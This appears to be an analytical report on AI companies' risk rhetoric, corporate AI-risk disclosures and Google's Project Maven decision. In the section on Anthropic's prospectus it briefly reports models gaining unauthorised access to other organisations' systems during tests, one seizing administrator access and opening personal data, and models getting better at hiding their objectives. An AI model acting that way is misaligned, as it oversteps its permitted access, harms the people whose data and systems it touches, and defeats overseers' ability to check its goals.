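Pérez-Urbina attributes the growing enthusiasm to technical breakthroughs, heavy investment, rivalry with China and a change of government in the United States. Pérez-Urbina also says executives were reacting against the talk of safety that dominated early 2023, noting that 18 of the 19 did not sign an open letter that March calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. That is weak evidence, because someone can fear a technology and still think a pause unwise. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the extinction statement two months later.

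### OpenAI's changing vocabulary

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, followed a single company over nearly a decade. They collected 454 documents that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Of these, 424 were articles on its website and 30 were research publications that used some form of the word "ethics". They grouped related words, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" count together, and tallied each group by year. These are some of the totals for the web articles:

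| Word group | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 16 | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 11 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Between 2022 and 2024, mentions of "safe" rose more than tenfold and mentions of "risk" more than eightfold. Only 16 of the 424 articles contain any form of the word "ethics", and the one that uses it most announces a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI labeled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them use the word in the text. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of 180. Two of the three publications that used it most had outside co-authors.

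Raw counts rise when a company publishes more or longer texts, as OpenAI had reason to do once it had a mass-market product. Uses per 1,000 words would be a fairer measure. More text can't fully explain the increase, though, because "alignment", the field's term for making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, became rarer between 2022 and 2024 while "safe" and "risk" multiplied. The 2025 figures stop in July, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 peak. At the same pace, the full year would have had about 550 uses of "safe" and 340 of "risk", below 2024 but well above 2023.

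Some words changed their meaning. Most of the 143 uses of "policy" in 2017 were technical and did not concern regulation. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, a policy is the rule by which the system picks its next action. Wilfley and colleagues identified the technical uses by checking the neighbouring words, which formed phrases such as "policy gradient". The word later came to refer more often to governance. Some mentions of "safe" in 2019 also have a technical source, as they refer to Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which OpenAI trained and tested learning systems.

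The yearly figures in the "ethics" row add up to 16, the number of articles containing the word, but five of those articles use it two or three times. The row may therefore count articles, while the other rows count uses. The correction would be small, since by the researchers' description the articles use the word at most 26 times across the whole period.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety. They argue that this favours staff who deal with technical risk and compliance over social scientists and the communities that AI affects. They also see significant ethics washing, but word counts cannot establish this, because an article about protecting children deals with an ethical question whether or not it uses the word "ethics".

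OpenAI's web articles used the word "risk" 12 times in 2021 and 386 times in 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, also from 2024, scored among the most enthusiastic texts in Pérez-Urbina's collection. The company was writing more about risk on its website while its chief executive was telling the general public about prosperity, so reading only one of the two would give a mistaken idea of how OpenAI was talking about AI.

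Regulators are a third audience. Evers's *Talking Past Each Other?* compares what Google, Microsoft and the European Commission wrote about ethical AI between 2017 and June 2023. When the subject was voluntary principles, the companies and the Commission used much the same language and avoided the same political conflicts. That agreement broke down after the Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2021. In their submissions to public consultations, the companies had to say which rules they would accept. Evers studied only two companies and does not claim that the proposal alone caused the change. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to read much into a company's general support for ethics or regulation before anyone has drafted a rule.

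### A split over extinction

Leaders of AI companies disagree sharply about whether the technology could wipe out humanity. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that it could, and Musk has said so for more than a decade. In the statements collected in Obsolete's December 2024 article *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, most heads of the largest technology companies dismissed the idea or avoided it.

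Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that rivals humans in all areas. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most developers depend on, compared AI to a microwave oven. When a television interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but did not answer the question.

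There are exceptions. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the extinction statement, although Nadella played down the danger. Pichai told an interviewer in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". Zuckerberg also narrowed his position. In April 2024 he limited his claim to the next year, saying that nothing his company or others would be working on in that time came close to posing an existential risk.

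Much of the growth in warnings came from the newer laboratories, while executives such as Bezos and Huang sounded about as confident as before.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI labs talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, to delay regulation, or to distract people from harms AI already causes. The argument began on the left, and Republican politicians including Ted Cruz and JD Vance later took up versions of it.

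Obsolete replies that the richest companies don't behave as the theory predicts. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms in December 2024. If talk of extinction served their interests, their leaders should have been spreading it. But according to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 hoping he would tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

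This is a good answer to the idea that the largest companies are conspiring, but a weaker one to the suspicion that warnings help the laboratories. The same warning could help OpenAI and be a nuisance to Microsoft. A young laboratory without profits has to convince investors and scarce researchers that its work is momentous, while Microsoft already has customers, who mostly want software that works.

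In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI and with no AI product to promote, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His tone softened as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity was going to go extinct, and said, "I think it's going to be great". His September 2024 essay did not mention extinction. Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer".

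The laboratories toned down their warnings just when they had the most to sell, which would be odd if the warnings were mainly a sales technique. The newsletter Obsolete suggests that they no longer needed fear to attract money and had begun to worry about regulators, though it allows that the executives may have changed their minds. An employee of one laboratory, who had talked privately with many of the people involved, told the newsletter that the concern behind the warnings was "usually" genuine.

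The softening doesn't prove that the laboratories were sincere, however. People who adjust their tone as their company's needs change may have done the same when the company needed attention. The early statements are the best evidence of sincerity, because any commercial return was remote and uncertain. Later statements, whether gloomy or cheerful, are weaker evidence of what people believed, because so many investors, customers and officials were listening.

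Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that worry about AI risk had peaked in 2023 and 2024, when some of the "least sensible voices" rose to the top, and that opportunity was now driving many political decisions. His long essay about bioterrorism, autocracy and job losses went against that mood, which counts against the idea that he simply says what is fashionable. Quartz criticized the warning as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital".

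In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei rejected the view, which he said had become popular in the industry, that AI needed "better marketing". He argued that people were worried because they correctly saw that the risks were real. He also proposed giving the US government the power to block models that present unacceptable risks. Asking for binding limits on his own company's products is more persuasive than a warning alone, though Anthropic could still gain if its rivals found the limits harder to meet.

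### Softer forecasts about jobs in 2026

Predictions of mass unemployment are easier to explain as marketing than predictions of extinction, because an employer may well want to buy software that can do a junior analyst's work. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies*, observed that such predictions may help justify the high valuations of some AI companies.

Amodei made the best-known warning about AI and jobs in May 2025, when he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He repeated the warning in January 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that he sounded different a year after the original prediction. Amodei now invoked the Jevons paradox, a nineteenth-century observation that using a resource more efficiently can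 increase total demand for it. He said that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive.

Three weeks later Altman went further, telling a Sydney conference by video that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to the host's account, Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026). He had expected AI to do more damage to entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reported the remark worldwide. Altman's essay of September 2024 had already predicted that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think", so the remark was less of a reversal than it appeared.

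Not everyone softened their warnings. In the same week, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Amodei wrote in his June essay that there was a "decent possibility" of significant, lasting job losses. He had cited the Jevons paradox as grounds for reassurance in May, but in a footnote to the June essay he doubted that it would save workers, since AI might advance too fast for it to operate. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), also from June, said that governments might have to consider the pace at which companies introduce AI.

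One explanation for the change of tone is that the jobs had not disappeared. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an analysis in July that found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, unemployment stood at 4.2% in June and had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often give to Anthropic's model Claude. However, hiring of young people in the most exposed occupations had weakened. Amodei's forecast runs to May 2030, so a stable labour market in 2026 makes it look less likely but doesn't refute it.

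Low unemployment helps explain why executives might soften their warnings, but it is less helpful in explaining when they did, because unemployment was also low in January, when Amodei repeated his. Chief executives in other industries had changed their minds sooner. In EY-Parthenon surveys, the share who expected AI to reduce their workforce fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 24% that December, Tech Brew reported. By May 2026 it was 20%, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Some executives told interviewers that AI was not performing as well as they had expected. If customers no longer believed AI would replace workers on a large scale, predicting it had become less useful as a sales pitch.

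Public hostility was also growing. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, then said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that the industry had to do "a much better job" of explaining the benefits. This was more than a month before Altman's speech in Sydney, so at least one senior person at OpenAI was already treating the company's message as a problem to fix. Altman's admission that he had been mistaken about jobs could still be true, even if he was also glad of a reason to make it.

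The change in rhetoric may also have had a financial motive. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* noted that it came as rumours spread that OpenAI and Anthropic would soon sell shares to the public. Il Post's *Ora le aziende di AI vogliono rassicurarci che andrà tutto bene* (2026) concluded that chief executives had realised that apocalyptic forecasts no longer helped business. The MIT economist David Autor told the *Wall Street Journal* that executives may have noticed that the labour market was not collapsing, and may also have realised that it is "bad business to say that your great new product will destroy the economy".

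The commercial explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Anthropic was just as close to a rumoured share sale, yet it kept publishing gloomy material. In September it set out three levels of disruption to the US job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026), a newspaper report on that work, highlighted the possibility that those jobs could go within four years. Reassurance about jobs also did not extend to other dangers, as Altman and Amodei both backed calls for a slowdown in AI development later that year.

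## What companies tell investors about AI risk

An executive can leave the dangers of AI out of an essay, but a company whose shares trade publicly in the United States must describe the most significant risks to its business in an annual report, called a 10-K, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. The report is harder to dismiss as public relations than a blog post, because if it is false or leaves out something important, the SEC can take action, shareholders can sue, and prosecutors may even charge executives with a crime. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds, which led to $8.2 billion in financial remedies.

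But the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list too many risks. An investor who loses money will struggle to argue that the company hid a risk it had named, so companies have reason to add a paragraph that takes little effort to write and might prevent a lawsuit. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

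The AI risks that companies must report to investors are those that also threaten the company. For example, a bank must tell investors that its AI system might wrongly turn down thousands of borrowers if lawsuits, fines or lost customers could seriously damage its business, but it can leave out harm that costs it nothing.

### The rise in mentions

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. They searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot", and found over 110,000 matches. They read a random sample of 385 matches, and all but two concerned AI. From this they estimate, with 95% confidence, that at least 98.78% of the matches were about AI.

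That check doesn't measure how many passages about AI the search missed, so the true figures may be slightly higher. The researchers also counted any mention of AI in the section headed "Risk Factors", whether or not it described a risk. When they read 495 of these sentences closely, they discarded 51 as headings or vague remarks such as "we use AI".

In 2020, 4% of companies mentioned AI in the section on risks. By 2024, 43% did, and most of the growth came in the last two years. The share that mentioned AI in the description of their business grew more slowly over the same period, from 12% to nearly 25%. As a result, 26% of companies named AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business, while 7% did the reverse.

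A company can face a risk from AI without selling or even using it. Baker Hughes, which makes energy technology, told investors that it expected more cyberattacks as attackers' tools, including AI, became more sophisticated. Many of the new mentions may be about hackers and competitors, so they don't show that 43% of companies see a danger in their own AI.

The pattern is similar in the United Kingdom. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) covers 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies incorporated and listed in the UK. It used a stricter test than the American study. An AI model read each passage that mentioned AI and labelled it a risk only if the company attributed a possible harm to AI. In a check against 474 passages labelled by a person, the model found 97% of the risk passages, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risks were correct.

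| Year of publication | Reports that mention using AI | Reports that mention AI risk | Reports with substantive AI risk disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13.8% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 20.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 22.5% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 25.8% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 36.8% | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 45.2% | 41.2% | 4.3% |

The British figures are dated by year of publication, whereas the American study uses the year a report covers. Most companies publish a few months after that year ends, so the American figure for 2024 should be compared with the British figure for 2025. The two figures are close, at 43% and 41.2%, even though the countries, regulators and methods differ.

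The last column shows that few reports discuss AI risk in substantive terms. Jaworski and Sutton call a passage boilerplate if it could appear unchanged in almost any report. A moderate passage names a particular concern, such as the cost of complying with AI regulation, without explaining how the harm would happen or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage explains how the harm would happen and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company that sets aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with European law by a stated date. Of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, only 67 were mainly substantive, and most of the rest were moderate.

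Jaworski and Sutton stress that the gap between all mentions and substantive ones has widened every year. Much of that is arithmetic, as they acknowledge. Between 2023 and 2025 the share of reports mentioning AI risk grew about fourfold and the share with substantive disclosure grew about three and a half times, so companies that raised the subject were only slightly vaguer than before. They were no more specific either, which is disappointing if they had spent two years studying how AI could hurt them. (A crowd of newcomers writing their first vague sentence could hide progress among companies that started earlier.)

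Larger companies were also more likely to mention AI risk. In 2025, 68.6% of reports from the FTSE 100, Britain's largest listed companies, mentioned it, compared with 6.4% of reports from AIM, a London market for smaller companies with lighter governance rules. In the entire collection, Jaworski and Sutton found only five passages, in four reports, that described harm AI had already caused.

### What the largest companies name and leave out

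Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI passages in the 2024 filings of 50 companies to find out what worried them. Ten were the largest listed American technology firms: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Netflix, Nvidia, Oracle and Tesla. The others came from two random samples, one of companies in general and one of companies that had just begun to name AI as a risk but did not describe it as part of their business.

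| Kind of risk | Sentences per filing, ten largest technology firms | Sentences per filing, random companies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, such as new rules, liability and copyright | 17 | 8 |
| Competitive, such as falling behind or investing too much | 11 | 6 |
| Societal, such as misuse, bias and loss of privacy | 8 | 4 |
| Reputational | 2 | 1 |

The technology firms wrote roughly twice as much as the randomly selected companies in every category, but in similar proportions. When they discussed harm to society, they tended to blame other people, such as those who supply faulty data or misuse a model. Meta wrote that it might not have "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" using the technology. The firms rarely acknowledged that their own decisions in building and releasing AI could contribute to the harm. None of the 50 companies mentioned AI causing job losses, damaging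 the environment, or acquiring dangerous capabilities.

A 10-K is only one place to mention a risk, and a company might discuss such matters elsewhere. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, therefore collected a wider range of documents. They took the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 from the next 900, and gathered 539 documents, including annual reports, AI principles, company policies and sustainability reports. For each company they recorded which of 24 AI risks it acknowledged, meaning that it recognised the risk as real or relevant, whether or not it described a response. An AI model made the first classification and a person reviewed each result. (Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and some of the companies in the sample fund the research group behind it.)

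Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a margin of error from 54% to 70%. The second figure depends on weighting. Each of the top 100 companies counts once, while each of the 100 sampled companies stands for nine. If 65 of the sampled companies acknowledged nothing, the calculation is:

**(32 × 1 + 65 × 9) ÷ 1,000 = 617 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 62%**

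So about 65% of the 900 smaller companies acknowledged no AI risk, roughly twice the rate among the top 100.

One study found that 43% of all American public companies mention AI risk, while another found that only 38% of the world's largest 1,000 companies acknowledge any. The figures are hard to compare directly because the studies count different things. None of the 24 risks in the second study covers losing customers to a rival with better AI or paying lawyers to interpret a new AI law, the subjects that dominate 10-K filings. More than half of the companies in the second study are also headquartered outside the United States.

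| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest companies | Estimate for the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |
| Misalignment (AI acting against human goals or values) | 2% | 0.2% |
| Racing to release AI at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% |
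| Concentration of power | 0% | 0.0% |

Saeri and colleagues compared these answers with 272 AI risk experts' ratings of how much harm each risk was likely to do by 2030, and found no clear relationship. Companies hardly mentioned concentration of power, racing or dangerous capabilities, which were among the five risks the experts considered most severe. People who study AI risk for a living may overestimate it, but even a sceptic might expect the companies building the technology to mention an unsafe race. Companies may leave these risks out partly because the harm would fall mostly on other people. For example, a company that gained enormous power through AI would have no reason to list that power as a risk to shareholders.

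Companies in sectors that experts considered more vulnerable to a risk were more likely to acknowledge it. Experts also judged how responsible different kinds of company, such as AI developers and users, were for dealing with each risk, but companies judged more responsible were no more likely to mention it.

The top 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the 13 (85%) acknowledged discrimination and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, though one more company would have raised the share for misalignment to 23%. The researchers also excluded model cards, the documents in which developers describe individual models, so they would have missed a developer that discussed misalignment only there. Still, the companies evidently found it easier to discuss discrimination, a standard subject of AI principles since 2018, than misalignment in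 company-wide documents.

The sample's biggest omission is companies that were private. It was based on a ranking by stock market value, which left out OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These include the companies whose leaders have warned most loudly about losing control of AI.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). Its risk section has about 69,800 words. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares this with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. By CBS News's count, the risk section fills 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages.

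However, length is a poor measure of concern. American annual reports have become longer and more repetitive, and prospectuses may well have too. Anthropic also has ordinary risks to explain, such as hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts it must pay even if customers use less of its product.

Anthropic's statements about AI are more unusual. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as reporting concerns, inside and outside Anthropic, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developed without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic also conceded that its existing safeguards were "incomplete" and that people had circumvented them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned its models had become better at hiding their objectives,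 which might make it harder to measure whether they were aligned. The company added that a catastrophe involving AI could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

The ten technology firms mostly blamed outsiders for possible harms, whereas Anthropic described misconduct by its own models. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model found a password, took administrator access, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It may have had little choice about disclosing the incidents, since a company that describes something as a mere possibility after it has happened risks a claim that it misled investors.

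Anthropic even listed its views on safety as a risk. It wrote that its public positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also mentioned possible investigations and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. The company had reason to worry, because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. It still told investors that it expected to keep speaking out about AI policy and supporting political groups.

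A company gives better evidence of conviction by planning to continue something it has described as costly than by only describing a danger. This evidence is limited, because listing risks does not oblige Anthropic to keep speaking out, or to slow down if the dangers grow. Anthropic acknowledged that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures, but that warning protects it from angry shareholders without committing it to wait for them to catch up.

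Critics object to the prospectus for different reasons. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it covers harm to other people only where that harm might become a cost to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention workers losing their skills. Chakravorti, who keeps a public register of harms from AI, wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to everyone else. This objection is really to what securities law requires, and Anthropic could fairly reply that a prospectus is for investors. But Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. That report would be a suitable place for the statement.

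In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing is too tame. It mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The contrast with its chief executive's public statements supports this reading. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, while the prospectus says that "concerns have been raised".

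Others again accused Anthropic of using its warnings as a sales technique, a practice critics have long called "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement*, signed by the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, among others, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its safety pledges.

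The prospectus is weak evidence for that, though it may be true of Anthropic's reputation as a whole. Anthropic opened the document with faster economic growth and cures for major diseases, where a company would put its sales pitch. The warning about humanity's survival is among the risk factors, in a cautious sentence about what would happen without proper safeguards. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question in September of how the lawyers working on the offering would handle the end of civilisation. They seem to have handled it much as lawyers handle other risks. Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", so it evidently saw candour as a legal risk.

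### Belief, imitation or legal caution

Mentions of AI risk probably grew partly because companies' circumstances changed. In Britain the share of reports that described using AI more than tripled between 2020 and 2025, and a company that starts to depend on AI takes on new risks. Mentions of AI risk tripled in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after the release of ChatGPT. Directors who had barely thought about AI in 2021 could sincerely have concluded by 2024 that it threatened their business.

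Legal caution would produce the same pattern. In 2024 the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, repeatedly warned American companies against "AI washing", or exaggerating what they do with AI. Companies that had boasted about AI might well have added some risks for balance. Yet British companies, which mostly answer to other regulators, increased their mentions of AI risk at about the same time and to about the same level. Gensler's warnings therefore can't be the whole explanation, although international law firms may have given similar advice in both countries.

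Caution explains why the disclosures are vague better than it explains their timing. A precise account of a weakness could help someone who later sues, whereas a general statement that AI "may" cause harm offers protection and reveals little. Companies may also not yet know enough to be specific. Jaworski and Sutton suggest, as one of several possible explanations, that boards may lack the processes, expertise or internal data to write in detail about AI.

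Companies may also have copied each other, since much of the language is general enough to reuse. But none of these studies traced wording from one company to the next. Researchers could test this by checking whether companies that share a law firm or an auditor added similar sentences in the same year. If they did, the rise in these disclosures would reflect the work of a few professional advisers more than the separate judgments of thousands of boards.

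These explanations imply different things about attitudes, but under any of them, it has become normal for large companies to name AI as a business risk, a real change since 2020. Naming a business risk falls far short of the concern about extinction or unsafe competition that some AI executives have expressed publicly. That concern was almost absent from listed companies' filings and policies before Anthropic's prospectus.

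### Whether disclosure changes conduct

Requiring even vague statements could be useful if it changed what companies did. The most encouraging evidence comes from climate policy. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies, according to a 2021 study that Saeri and colleagues cite. The comparison matters because emissions might have been falling everywhere.

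Saeri and colleagues compare AI disclosure today to climate disclosure before companies had a common format. They propose that every large company report on a short list of shared risks, plus others specific to its industry and its role in AI. A bank, for example, would report on fraud, and a bank that deploys AI agents would also report on the risks of several agents interacting. Companies would have to say which risk each precaution addresses. At present, 71 of the largest 100 companies describe some precaution, but they rarely connect it to a particular risk.

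The climate result may not carry over to AI. British companies had to publish a number, which investors and campaigners could track over time and compare across companies. A company can satisfy a rule about naming risks by adding a sentence that doesn't show whether its products have become safer. Cybersecurity is a closer and less encouraging parallel. After the SEC issued guidance, companies wrote more about their cyber risks, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality of the information improved.

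Voluntary schemes have had similar problems. In the first round of the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting framework, 24 organisations described how they manage AI risks, and reviewers found the answers too general to compare or verify. A new version from May 2026 has more structured questions, but a company can still complete it without naming any of the risks it faces.

An AI rule modelled on emissions reporting would need something to count, such as the number of times a company's models gained access to systems without permission, which Anthropic disclosed for its cybersecurity tests. But a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them and appear more dangerous than a careless rival. Regulators would therefore have to set common rules for what to look for, as well as what to report.

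For financial years beginning in 2026 or later, boards that follow the UK Corporate Governance Code will have to declare whether their most important internal controls worked effectively. The requirement isn't specific to AI and doesn't apply to companies on AIM. If companies covered by the code begin to describe their AI controls in more detail while AIM companies do not, that would suggest the requirement led to fuller disclosure, but it wouldn't show whether the controls themselves had improved.

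## Staff protests and outside audits since 2018

Two corporate decisions from 2018 are unusually well documented. Google let a military contract lapse after its staff protested, and three companies corrected their face-analysis software after researchers published its error rates. Company filings rarely explain why managers gave up a contract or rebuilt a product, so we have to reconstruct such decisions individually.

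### How a case can support a causal claim

The order of events is the easiest thing to check. If Google had decided to leave Project Maven before its staff objected, their objections couldn't have caused the decision. But objections that came before the announcement don't prove much, because a company may announce a decision months after making it.

The company's own explanation also helps, depending on its intended audience. Press officers write statements to make the company look good, but a manager who admits to colleagues that the company gave in to critics has less reason to make it up, since the admission is embarrassing and may invite more protests.

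A more demanding check is to look at similar companies that nobody was criticising. If they made the same change at the same time, the cause was probably something that affected the whole industry, such as a new technical method or the threat of a law. If they didn't, criticism becomes a more likely explanation. We also have to consider other possible causes, such as a contract that was losing money or an upgrade engineers had already scheduled.

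A case that passes all these checks shows that pressure worked once, but it doesn't show how often pressure works. Green reports that when engineers protest, they often resign or are replaced, and the company continues as before.

### Google and Project Maven

Google signed the Maven contract in September 2017, as part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of its cloud business, into a government market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated (Fortune, *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). The news site Gizmodo revealed the work in March 2018, according to Gray's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018).

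More than 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Sundar Pichai cancel the project immediately, and that Google publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018) quotes their warning that the contract would harm Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent". They knew managers might point out that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, and argued, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams (2018), that Google's history, motto and reach into billions of lives set it apart.

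Google defended the contract at first. Greene tried to reassure staff at a company-wide meeting, and the company later described its part in Maven as "non-offensive", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. At least a dozen employees resigned (Kelleher says dozens). At a meeting on 1 June 2018, Greene told cloud staff that there would be no new contract when the current one ended in March 2019. People who were there told Gizmodo that she had called the backlash terrible for the company and said Google wouldn't choose to pursue Maven now. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes their account.

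There is strong evidence that staff pressure led Google not to renew its Pentagon contract. The protest came first, and a senior manager gave it as the reason at an internal meeting, although some of her listeners may have signed the letter, which gave her some reason to tell them they had won. Microsoft and Amazon had the same customer and faced the same laws, but neither announced that it was leaving. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) also reported in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google hoped to head off a rebellion.

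But Google gave up less than the staff had asked for. It let an 18-month contract run to its end, which is cheaper than breaking one, so its work on Maven continued for another nine months. Greene's division was also competing for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars. The Pentagon lost one supplier for one project because of the protest, but Google had not ruled out other military work.

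Google published its AI principles six days after Greene's announcement. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* cites an Associated Press report that the company had been working on a patchwork of such policies for years. The protest may therefore have sped up work that was already under way, and it probably influenced what the principles said about weapons.

Google's principles ruled out four kinds of AI: technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people; surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"; and technologies whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google allowed itself an exception to the first where it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". It also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity,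 training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Those words probably wouldn't have ruled out Maven. Software that picks out objects in drone footage doesn't injure anyone by itself, although it could help someone aim a strike, which was what worried the staff. They had asked for a ban on warfare technology and received a narrower one on weapons. The principles may still have influenced Google's decision to drop out of the competition for JEDI in October 2018. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit them, but also that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, which would have been reason enough to withdraw.

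### Google removes the pledge

All four exclusions were still on Google's website on 30 January 2025, according to an archived copy cited in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025), but were gone on 4 February. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced new principles in *Responsible AI*, a Google blog post that also covered the company's annual report on responsible AI and an update to its safety framework. The post doesn't contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance", and a spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about either.

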